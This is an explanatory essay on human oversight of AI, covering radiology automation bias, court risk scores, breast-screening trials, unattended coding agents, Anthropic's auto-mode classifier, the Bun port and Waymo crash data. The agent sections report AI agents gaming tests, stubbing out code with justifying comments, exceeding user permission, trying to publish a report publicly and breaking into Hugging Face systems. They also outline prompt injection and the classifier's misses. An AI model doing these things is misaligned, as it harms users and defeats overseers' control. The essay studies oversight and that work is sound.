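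In one of the experiments, human involvement lowered the AI's accuracy on one task and raised it on another. The AI alone was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, four points below the AI alone, so they must have overturned at least 5% of its correct answers. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors.

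Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. That is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. Results also depended on the type of task. When choosing from a fixed set of options, human-machine pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.27). When creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image, their average effect was positive but too uncertain to rule out zero.

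Part of the overall shortfall may be a statistical artefact. When a person and an AI are about equally good, which one scores higher in a given experiment depends on chance, so the higher score tends to slightly overstate true ability. This effect is small when one is far better than the other. A bigger limitation is that researchers chose the tasks, which may not resemble the work that people and AI share outside the laboratory. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular workplace.

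Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, using 420 papers that hardly overlapped with the earlier set. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = +0.53). Among the 171 results that also included the AI alone, pairs again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some details may be wrong. But such mistakes would be unlikely to reproduce the earlier pattern so closely.

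A person using a strong machine's advice can still do much worse than the machine alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026), describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to the language model GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, compared with median scores of 76% for doctors who had access to it and 74% for those who didn't.

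Sánchez offers an explanation that the trial did not test. A radiologist can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Programmers who review AI-written code face the same difficulty.

### What happens when the machine is wrong

Automation bias lowers *c* directly, because a reviewer who leans towards the machine's answer accepts more of its errors. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), with 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a standard category of suspicion, and saw a category that they believed an AI system had suggested but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

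| Radiologists | Chose the right category when the suggestion was right | Chose the right category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the review formula, the last column is *c*, and the share of correct suggestions that the radiologists rejected is *f*. For the inexperienced group, both are about 20%. With 30% of the suggestions wrong, as in the main part of the experiment, the formula gives this group a final error rate of about 38%, so they would have done better to accept every suggestion unread. It gives the very experienced group a rate of about 29%, almost the same as that of the suggestions alone.

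The experiment probably exaggerates the problem. No hospital would keep a system that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, no patient's health depended on the answers, and a wrong category is often less serious than a missed cancer. The experiment also had no round in which the radiologists read unaided, so it is hard to know how many of these mammograms they would have got wrong anyway.

In another experiment, ten British screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that the readers looked less often and more briefly at the cancers in these cases, as AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports. They had apparently taken the absence of a mark to mean that there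 was nothing to find. The study was small and contained far more AI errors than a normal day's work, but missing marks are a particular worry because nothing on the screen prompts a second look.

False alarms from software mislead experts less than inexperienced reviewers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for bulges in the arteries of the brain. Where the software raised a false alarm, the inexperienced readers confidently called the artery normal in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the software. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. The software also helped the group catch more of the real bulges, 97% compared with 88% without it. Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to order follow-up tests after a false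 alarm, even if they disagreed with it, for fear of being sued.

Neither warnings nor training reliably removes the bias. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even when told the system was unreliable. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. The problem also extends to human advice, since in another experiment wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when the researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to a machine.

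### Risk scores in court

Many American courts give judges a computed score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. The judge makes the decision, so the arrangement depends on the judge knowing when to overrule the score.

In a 2019 study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, members of the public read descriptions of real defendants and predicted what each would do if released. People who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted better than people who did not, but worse than the score alone. They could not judge the accuracy of the score or of their own predictions. They also used the score unevenly, in ways that raised their predictions of risk for black defendants and lowered them for white ones. A reviewer meant to correct a score's unfairness may therefore add to it.

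Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether the judge saw an algorithm's risk score in a given case. Seeing the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, but relying on the score without the judge would have produced worse decisions.

The two results differ partly because *c* and *f* are much harder to measure in a court than in a laboratory. If a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back for trial. Researchers can count the defendants whom a judge wrongly released, but have to estimate how many the judge wrongly held.

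### Sharing the work in Swedish breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram, and the second can see what the first decided. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading supported by Transpara, an AI system.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial in which software gave each examination in the AI-supported arm a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists first read the images without the marks. The radiologists always decided whether to recall a woman for more tests. Before each session, they rolled a die to determine which arm's examinations they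 would read.

The scores sorted the examinations well. About 7% of the first 40,000 women in the supported arm scored 10, and these women had 208 of the 244 cancers that the radiologists found. The radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 women who scored 7 or lower, or about one in 5,000 examinations. A second radiologist would have spent a great deal of time reading that group's examinations, with very little benefit.

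The results for all the women come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
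|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening in the supported arm found more cancers, with about the same rate of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. An increase in cancers found that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

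The 12% fall in interval cancers is less certain. The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise them by more than 20%. It showed this but did not establish a fall, because the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 expert-panel paper, also treats the drop as non-significant, although the panel strongly favours AI-supported reading.

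Screening in the supported arm found 76 more cancers, but the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers must therefore have been ones that would have stayed hidden for at least another screening round. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The panel favors the first interpretation because most were small, invasive and had not spread. However, the supported arm also had 68 in situ cancers, which are still confined to where they began, compared with 45 in the other arm, and some of those never progress. None of the three analyses measured deaths.

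MASAI does not contradict the findings of Vaccaro and colleagues, because it had no arm in which the software decided alone. Radiologists with AI did better than radiologists without it, which is also the usual result in the experiments. The radiologists still contributed by deciding which flagged women to recall. The software flagged 490 of the first 40,000 women as extra high risk, and the radiologists recalled 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have sent about 300 more women for tests.

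All the reading took place at one centre, with one make of X-ray machine and one AI system, and 15 of the 16 radiologists had over two years' experience. A clinic with less experienced staff might catch fewer of the software's mistakes.

### Ways to improve a review

Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the machine's answer can compare it with their own. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, participants judged each image before and after seeing the AI's output. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) when it was wrong. Judging first limits the harm from the AI's errors but does not prevent it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of trainee radiologists, some became more or less confident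 in a judgement they had not changed, mainly because they trusted the AI more than themselves.

Reviewers who form an independent opinion before seeing the machine's output may also lose some of the time it was supposed to save. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds, but the radiologists looked at the software's marks before the plain images.

Selective referral sends people only the outputs most likely to be wrong, which can make review worthwhile even if the reviewer gets no better. Suppose the machine that makes ten errors in 1,000 outputs can pick out 100 doubtful ones that include eight of the errors. A reviewer with the same *c* of 30% and *f* of 1% corrects 2.4 errors and spoils about one correct output. That leaves about 8.5 errors, compared with ten without review and 17 when the same reviewer checks everything. If the reviewer uses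 the time saved to correct 60% of the referred errors, about six remain.

Referring only the machine's uncertain outputs to a person works only if its confidence is a good guide to its mistakes. High-confidence errors go unreviewed, so someone should also check a random sample of the outputs that the machine did not refer. MASAI avoided the problem by having at least one radiologist read every examination.

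Lång and colleagues also used automation bias on purpose. They showed the radiologists every risk score, expecting the scores to make them more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of low-risk ones. This shifts the balance between *c* and *f* in a sensible direction for each group, as long as the scores are good. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists who get used to a reliable system may depend on it too much.

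Independent evidence helps because a reviewer who sees only the machine's report can't tell what it left out. In an experiment by Shin, the language model GPT-4o was given written descriptions of chest scans and asked to assess a lung nodule in detail. It mentioned a life-threatening problem elsewhere in the scan, such as a collapsed lung, only 8% of the time, but nearly always did when asked to report everything important. A doctor who read only the nodule report could find it accurate and never learn of the other problem. A separate check with open-ended instructions recovered every omitted finding in 24 test cases. The cases were artificial, but the check requires little enough extra work to be worth trying.

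Screening can also keep the human and machine opinions apart. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A case with an AI score above a set limit went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything. The AI's result could therefore add a suspicion but could not cause a radiologist to dismiss one. This method saves no human reading.

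Time affects *c* more obviously than any of these. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer that the AI handled badly. Faas and colleagues cite four things an overseer needs to be effective: the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the case, control over their own actions (which fatigue can take away) and the motivation to do the job properly. An employer who sets an impossible pace can satisfy a legal duty of human oversight, such as the European Union's, on paper and still fail to meet all four conditions.

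In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested other remedies, including showing how confident the system is, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The evidence for the first two is mixed. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence levels nor explanations significantly changed how well human-AI pairs performed. Their 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but not to outperforming the better of the person and the AI. Assigning the person and the AI different parts of a task in advance looks more promising. In the 2026 analysis, this was associated with better results on both measures, although studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

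Seeding the output with test errors is the most direct way to measure *c*. Airport security has done this for years, with software that inserts pictures of guns or knives into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners afterwards whether they caught them. Seeding also makes targets less rare, which should counter the effect that Wolfe and colleagues measured. About 100 seeded errors are enough to estimate a *c* of 60% to within ten percentage points. At a natural error rate of 1%, a reviewer would have to check 10,000 outputs to encounter 100 real errors, and nobody would know for certain which outputs were wrong. But the seeded errors have to resemble the machine's real mistakes, and someone has to remove any that the reviewer misses before they take effect.

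Even a good reviewer cannot find some faults by checking outputs one at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors had handled the alerts one patient at a time, so they had no way to count the sepsis patients who had triggered no alert. To find that kind of fault, someone has to compare thousands of outputs with what later happened to the patients.

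## Software agents that run unattended

An AI agent is headless when a script or schedule starts it and nobody is at the screen while it works. AI agents may run hundreds of commands before anyone sees a result, and some commands, such as deleting a database, take effect at once. By contrast, a doctor can reject an AI system's diagnosis before anyone acts on it.

### How a headless agent works

Suppose a company wants to update the components of its website every Sunday at 2 a.m. A timer starts the agent with a written instruction to install the new versions, run the tests and fix whatever fails. The agent then repeats four steps:

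1. The program sends a language model the instruction, a list of available tools and a record of everything done so far.
2. The model returns a request to use one of the tools, for example to run the tests.
3. The program runs the tool.
4. The program adds the tool's output, such as a list of three failed tests, to the record and goes back to step 1.

The cycle ends when the model returns a final report instead of a request, or when the program reaches a limit on time, money or steps. The model takes the operator's place in this loop. An agent with access to a command line can take an almost unlimited range of actions, whereas a thermostat can take only two. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, so tests before release cannot cover them all.

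Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in which a user was present. The agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. The longest one in a thousand stretches of work lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. Some companies also leave such agents running overnight. At Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, research agents have finished changes ready for engineers to review in the morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

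### Approving, interrupting and reviewing

A person can approve each action, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review the finished work.

| | Approving each action | Watching and interrupting | Reviewing the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | One command at a time | A running log | Changed files and test results |
| When they can act | Before the action | During the run | After the run |
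| Can they prevent an irreversible action? | Yes, if they recognise it | Only if they are faster than the agent | No |
| Does it work with nobody at the screen? | No | No | Yes |

Software suits the last arrangement unusually well. Programmers keep every earlier version of their code, so an agent can work on a separate copy and a reviewer can throw the copy away. But this undoes only changes to the code, not other actions such as sending an email during the run.

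Users of Claude Code tend to move from approving to watching. Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is one stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.)

Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise, but in a different way. That is plausible, but the interruption rate does not show whether they stepped in when it mattered. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who persist for 750 sessions may also have been more confident from the start.

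Someone has to notice a problem before they can interrupt an unattended agent. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test broke into computer systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's incident report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

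### Why approval becomes a habit

Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for permission to run a command, according to Anthropic. This alone does not show that they are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

Better evidence comes from an experiment for which Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

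The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so developers protecting their own company's data might do better. Anthropic also benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. But the fall from 17% to 5% is harder to attribute to the artificial setting, because the stakes were equally low throughout. It also fits the decline in attention that Mackworth measured.

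Mitchell and colleagues call the habit "approval fatigue" and blame the way companies design agents. The user has to both pursue a goal and supervise the agent, which produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers who stop writing code may lose the ability to judge it, and that companies may train the next models on these careless approvals.

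The argument about fatigue is well supported, but the one about skill is more speculative because coding agents are too new for long-term studies. Mitchell and colleagues propose adding deliberate pauses at important points, rotating supervisors, and giving them practice at the underlying work.

### Software as the approver

Anthropic has instead replaced most approvals with a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks an action. It made this "auto mode" the default for several groups of Claude Code users in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read information go ahead, as do changes to files inside the project, which a person can undo later. Almost everything else goes to the classifier.

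The classifier first runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, then examines any flagged actions more carefully. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could influence its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach.

In the experiment with the testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers had approved 800 of those 937, and they rejected six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the total only to 943, while keeping every approval prompt.

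The classifier did less well on real mistakes. It missed 17% of the 52 cases Anthropic collected in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 10% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the user's instructions as consent. An instruction to "clean up" some proposed changes, for example, does not clearly permit overwriting their history.

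Data from ordinary use also favours the classifier. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested. This evidence is less convincing because users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

An agent can also go wrong through prompt injection, in which somebody hides an instruction in a web page or a file and the agent follows it as though it came from the user. Anthropic commissioned a test in which none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. This is only weak evidence that the classifier helps, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode.

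If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, the agent stops and a person takes over the approvals. In a headless run nobody is there to take over, so Anthropic's system ends the run. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions on ordinary work, and at that rate false alarms alone would bring a run to 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions on average. Like the detector on an unattended lathe, the classifier needs a low false-alarm rate for work to continue overnight.

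### How well people check an agent's work

When nobody approves the individual actions, a person can still review what the agent produced. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of review, each with 12 people. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser while its user looks on.

In the first study, people used the agent on several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though each user could see every step and screenshot. In another task, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping basket that held two, and the user believed the log. Participants found the full record long and repetitive.

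The second study compared three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach was reasonable. A sensible plan can hide a mistake in one step, such as reading last year's ticket prices.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster (*g* = −0.65 for time taken), but their accuracy barely changed (*g* = 0.18), and when they missed an error they felt more confident than users of the old display (*g* = 0.85). With 12 participants, the study was too small to rule out a real gain in accuracy. The increase in misplaced confidence is still worrying, because a confident reviewer is less likely to check again.

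### Code that nobody reads

Some programmers practice "dark factory" software development, in which people write specifications and tests, agents write the code, and nobody reads it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) traces the name to Dan Shapiro's five-level scale of AI-assisted programming, whose top level is the dark factory.

The best-known example is a three-person team at StrongDM, a security software company. McCarthy, StrongDM's chief technology officer, founded the team in July 2025. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives the team's two rules: people must not write code, and they must not review it.

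At first the agents' code passed its tests in useless ways. A function that always returns "true" passes any test that only looks for "true". An agent can also rewrite a test to match faulty code if both are stored in the same place. The team therefore wrote "scenarios", descriptions of what a user does from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. A language model judges how the software performs in each scenario. The team measures quality by "satisfaction", the share of all runs that would probably satisfy the user.

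Running thousands of scenarios an hour against real services such as Slack or Google Drive would exceed those services' usage limits, so StrongDM's AI team had agents build imitations of six services. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, explains that the agents worked from each service's public documentation. To check the imitations, the team required them to work with the software that programmers normally use to connect to the real services.

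That check matters because the product and the imitation, like the two boiler switches, could share a fault. If agents misread Slack's documentation the same way when building both, every scenario would pass, but the product would fail with the real Slack. Software that other people wrote for the real service provides more independent evidence. The model that judges the scenarios may still share blind spots with the model that wrote the code.

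An average can also hide the failures that matter most. A satisfaction of 99% over 10,000 runs still includes 100 failures. In a program that controls who may use a company's systems, one such failure could leave a dismissed employee with access. Willison, a programmer who was impressed by the team's work when he saw it in October 2025, says security software is the last place he would expect unreviewed code.

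McCarthy has published no defect counts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the method produces good software. The method is also expensive, as he recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on using AI models. Willison says the approach interests him far less if it really adds $20,000 a month per engineer.

### The port of Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a larger project from May 2026, in which agents translated Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and people download it over 22 million times a month. Many of its crashes came from mistakes in handling memory, which Rust can often detect before the program runs. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to translate its 535,496 lines of code by hand. The agents took 11 days and used about $165,000 worth of computing.

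Sumner first spent three hours working out translation rules with the model and tried them on three files. He then ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. In a typical workflow, one copy wrote or corrected code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the reasoning of the copy that made them.

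Sumner supervised the workflows for most of the 11 days, so they did not run entirely unattended. He read their output, and when he saw a repeated mistake, he changed the agents' instructions and left the code itself to them. At one point, agents were replacing code that would not compile with empty stand-ins and justifying this in long comments. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. This is what Sheridan and Hennessy meant by monitoring, intervening and teaching.

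Several things checked the result:

- Rust's compiler, which initially reported about 16,000 errors.
- Bun's existing tests, which made over a million separate checks on each of the three systems for which Sumner gives figures.
- The reviewing copies of Claude.
- Sumner himself, who read part of the code beside the original.

He merged the new version once every test had passed on all six platforms Bun supports. By July, he and his colleagues had fixed all 19 known bugs introduced by the translation. One occurred because Zig always ran a line of code inside an assertion, while Rust left it out of the release build.

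Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that the tests missed the bugs in the old version, so they were too weak to justify accepting a million new lines. Kelley created Zig, the language that Bun abandoned, and he calls the code "unreviewed", which overlooks Sumner's reading and the AI reviewers. But he is right that passing the old tests shows only that the new program behaves like the old one in the situations they cover. The compiler also rules out many memory errors, except in the roughly 4% of the code where programmers have relaxed its rules. Neither check catches a new logic error that no test reaches, which may be how the 19 faults got through.

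Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he had reason to present the project as a success, but some of his account can be checked. He says that Claude Code has run on the new version since June and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code in July and found a version of Bun that had not been officially released. Months of quiet use make frequent, serious faults unlikely, although Claude Code does not use all of Bun's features.

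Unlike most projects, the translation also had the advantage of an existing program that defined what the new one should do, and of tests that worked whichever language Bun was written in. A team building something new, like StrongDM's, has to write that definition itself, and agents can fully satisfy a definition that leaves out something important.

### More code than anyone can review

The new version of Bun added 1,009,272 lines. Someone who reads 400 lines an hour would need about 2,500 hours to review them, which is more than a year of full-time work. At their fastest, the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute, and each minute's output would take that reader over three hours to review.

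Everyday work poses a smaller version of the same problem. Programmers submit changes as "pull requests", which a colleague reviews and then merges into the main code or rejects. Anthropic says that people in companies that use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. That may be because the most enthusiastic users adopted it first, but if auto mode does increase output, reviewers must either spend about 25% more time reviewing or give each request about 20% less time.

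Companies often use the revert rate, the share of merged changes that someone later undoes, to judge whether quality has suffered. If a team goes from 100 merged changes a month to 200 and its revert rate stays at 2%, that is good evidence that it isn't merging a lot of obviously broken code. But reverts have still doubled from two to four a month, so users may encounter twice as many faults.

The revert rate also misses many faults. It counts a fault only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of repairing it. Agents make repairs easier, so reverts may become rarer even if faults do not. The translation of Bun introduced 19 known faults, but nobody reverted it, so by this measure it would count as a complete success. A steady merge rate could mean that the changes are as good as before or that hurried reviewers are missing more faults. Counting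 the faults that reach users over several months would be a better test.

### Asking only before irreversible actions

The experiment with the testers is strong evidence for using fewer prompts. The reason to keep some is that reviewing an agent's work later can't recover a deleted database or undo a password leak. Anthropic describes an agent in its own offices that tried to publish a report on a public website after failing to upload it to an internal drive. The classifier blocked that attempt, but it misses others, and Anthropic still recommends that people review risky changes to important systems.

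One compromise is for the agent to ask for approval only before irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions were irreversible. At that rate, an agent would request approval about eight times in a run of 1,000 actions. The estimate is rough because a language model classified each action without seeing the rest of the run.

Asking for approval less often may not be enough, because the testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual commands. Many of the rejected plans must have been turned down out of preference, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a proposal they can understand. A prompt that reads "this will delete 40,000 customer records, and the last backup is from Friday" should work better than one that shows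 only the command.

Engineers can also shorten the list of irreversible actions. A recent backup makes a deletion reversible, an outbox that holds emails for an hour gives someone time to cancel them, and an agent without the password to the live database cannot damage it. A headless agent can then do the reversible work overnight and leave its few remaining questions for the morning. But it needs a safe place to stop, because an agent that pauses halfway through moving customer records between databases may leave both unusable until someone arrives.

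## Accident records with a driver, a supervising driver and no driver

A team that lets agents write code overnight rarely knows how many faults reach its users. Road crashes have much better records, because police forces, insurers and regulators all count them. In a few American cities, human drivers and driverless cars now share the same streets, so researchers can compare the two, although the comparison is easy to get wrong.

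### What a fair comparison needs

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) concludes that Waymo's robotaxis are less dangerous than human drivers, although its data show them with nearly twice the crash rate. From 2021 to 2024, the robotaxis drove about 50 million miles without a driver and had 372 reported crashes on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had about 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund.

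The two rates cover different sets of crashes. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact between an automated car and something else. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it causes an injury or about $1,000 of damage, and often don't report it even then. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each robotaxi crash and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 64 of the 372. Counting only those crashes lowers Waymo's rate to 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

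This method depends on judgement, but Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes at the human rate. To match that, the researchers would have to have wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 crashes they left out. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model apply a written version of the same test. The model classed 27% of crashes across the industry as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 22% for Teoh and colleagues. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, its rate would still be about 60% below the human one.

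The accident records being compared must also come from similar roads. Teoh and colleagues left out motorways, where Waymo did not yet run cars without drivers. Even within a city, a car meets more hazards downtown than in the suburbs, so Waymo weights its human benchmark towards the districts where its own cars drive most.

A less obvious mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so the human figure has to count vehicles too. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate with human crashes per mile makes the fleet look 1.8 times as bad as it is.

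### Waymo's record by type of crash

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed 2025 paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues on Waymo's research team, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. The researchers took Waymo's crash data from the company's federal reports and built the human benchmark from police records and traffic counts for the same places and types of road. To reduce the reporting problem, they included only crashes in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off.

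They sorted the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction compared with human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, with 96% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer airbag crashes (76% to 98%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists also fell significantly, and no type was significantly more common. Serious injuries were down by 85%, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

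In June 2026 Waymo (2026) extended the comparison to more than 220 million miles, up to the end of March. It reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment and 82% fewer with any injury. A later release covers 271.3 million miles, up to the end of June. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and the other two figures are unchanged. The table gives the injury crashes in that release for the main crash types.

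| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Follow-on from another crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | −82% |

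Almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and in most rear-end collisions another driver runs into the robotaxi. In Jang's data, which cover all companies, automated cars in the more severe rear-end crashes were struck about eight times as often as they struck someone else. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human drivers, which is evidence against some people's suspicion that robotaxis cause these crashes by braking abruptly. That estimate is based on 13 crashes, and its margin of error just includes no difference.

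Part of the 82% reduction comes from a correction for unreported crashes. The US road safety regulator estimates that police never learn of about 32% of injury crashes, and Waymo raises the human benchmark to account for them. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo does not correct the benchmark for serious injuries, which if anything makes that comparison less favorable to Waymo.

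### Three serious crashes

The most striking figure, 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, is based on very few crashes. Waymo also reports "55 fewer" crashes, which together with the percentage implies about 58 expected from human drivers and three involving Waymo. The city results fit this, with two crashes in San Francisco, one in Phoenix and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta.

If the number of serious crashes a fleet has in a given distance varies only by chance, a count of three is compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing these limits by the expected number of crashes gives the uncertainty in the reduction. The table shows this uncertainty for the last three releases, treating the human benchmark as exact. The figures for the earlier two come from Waymo's December and March pages.

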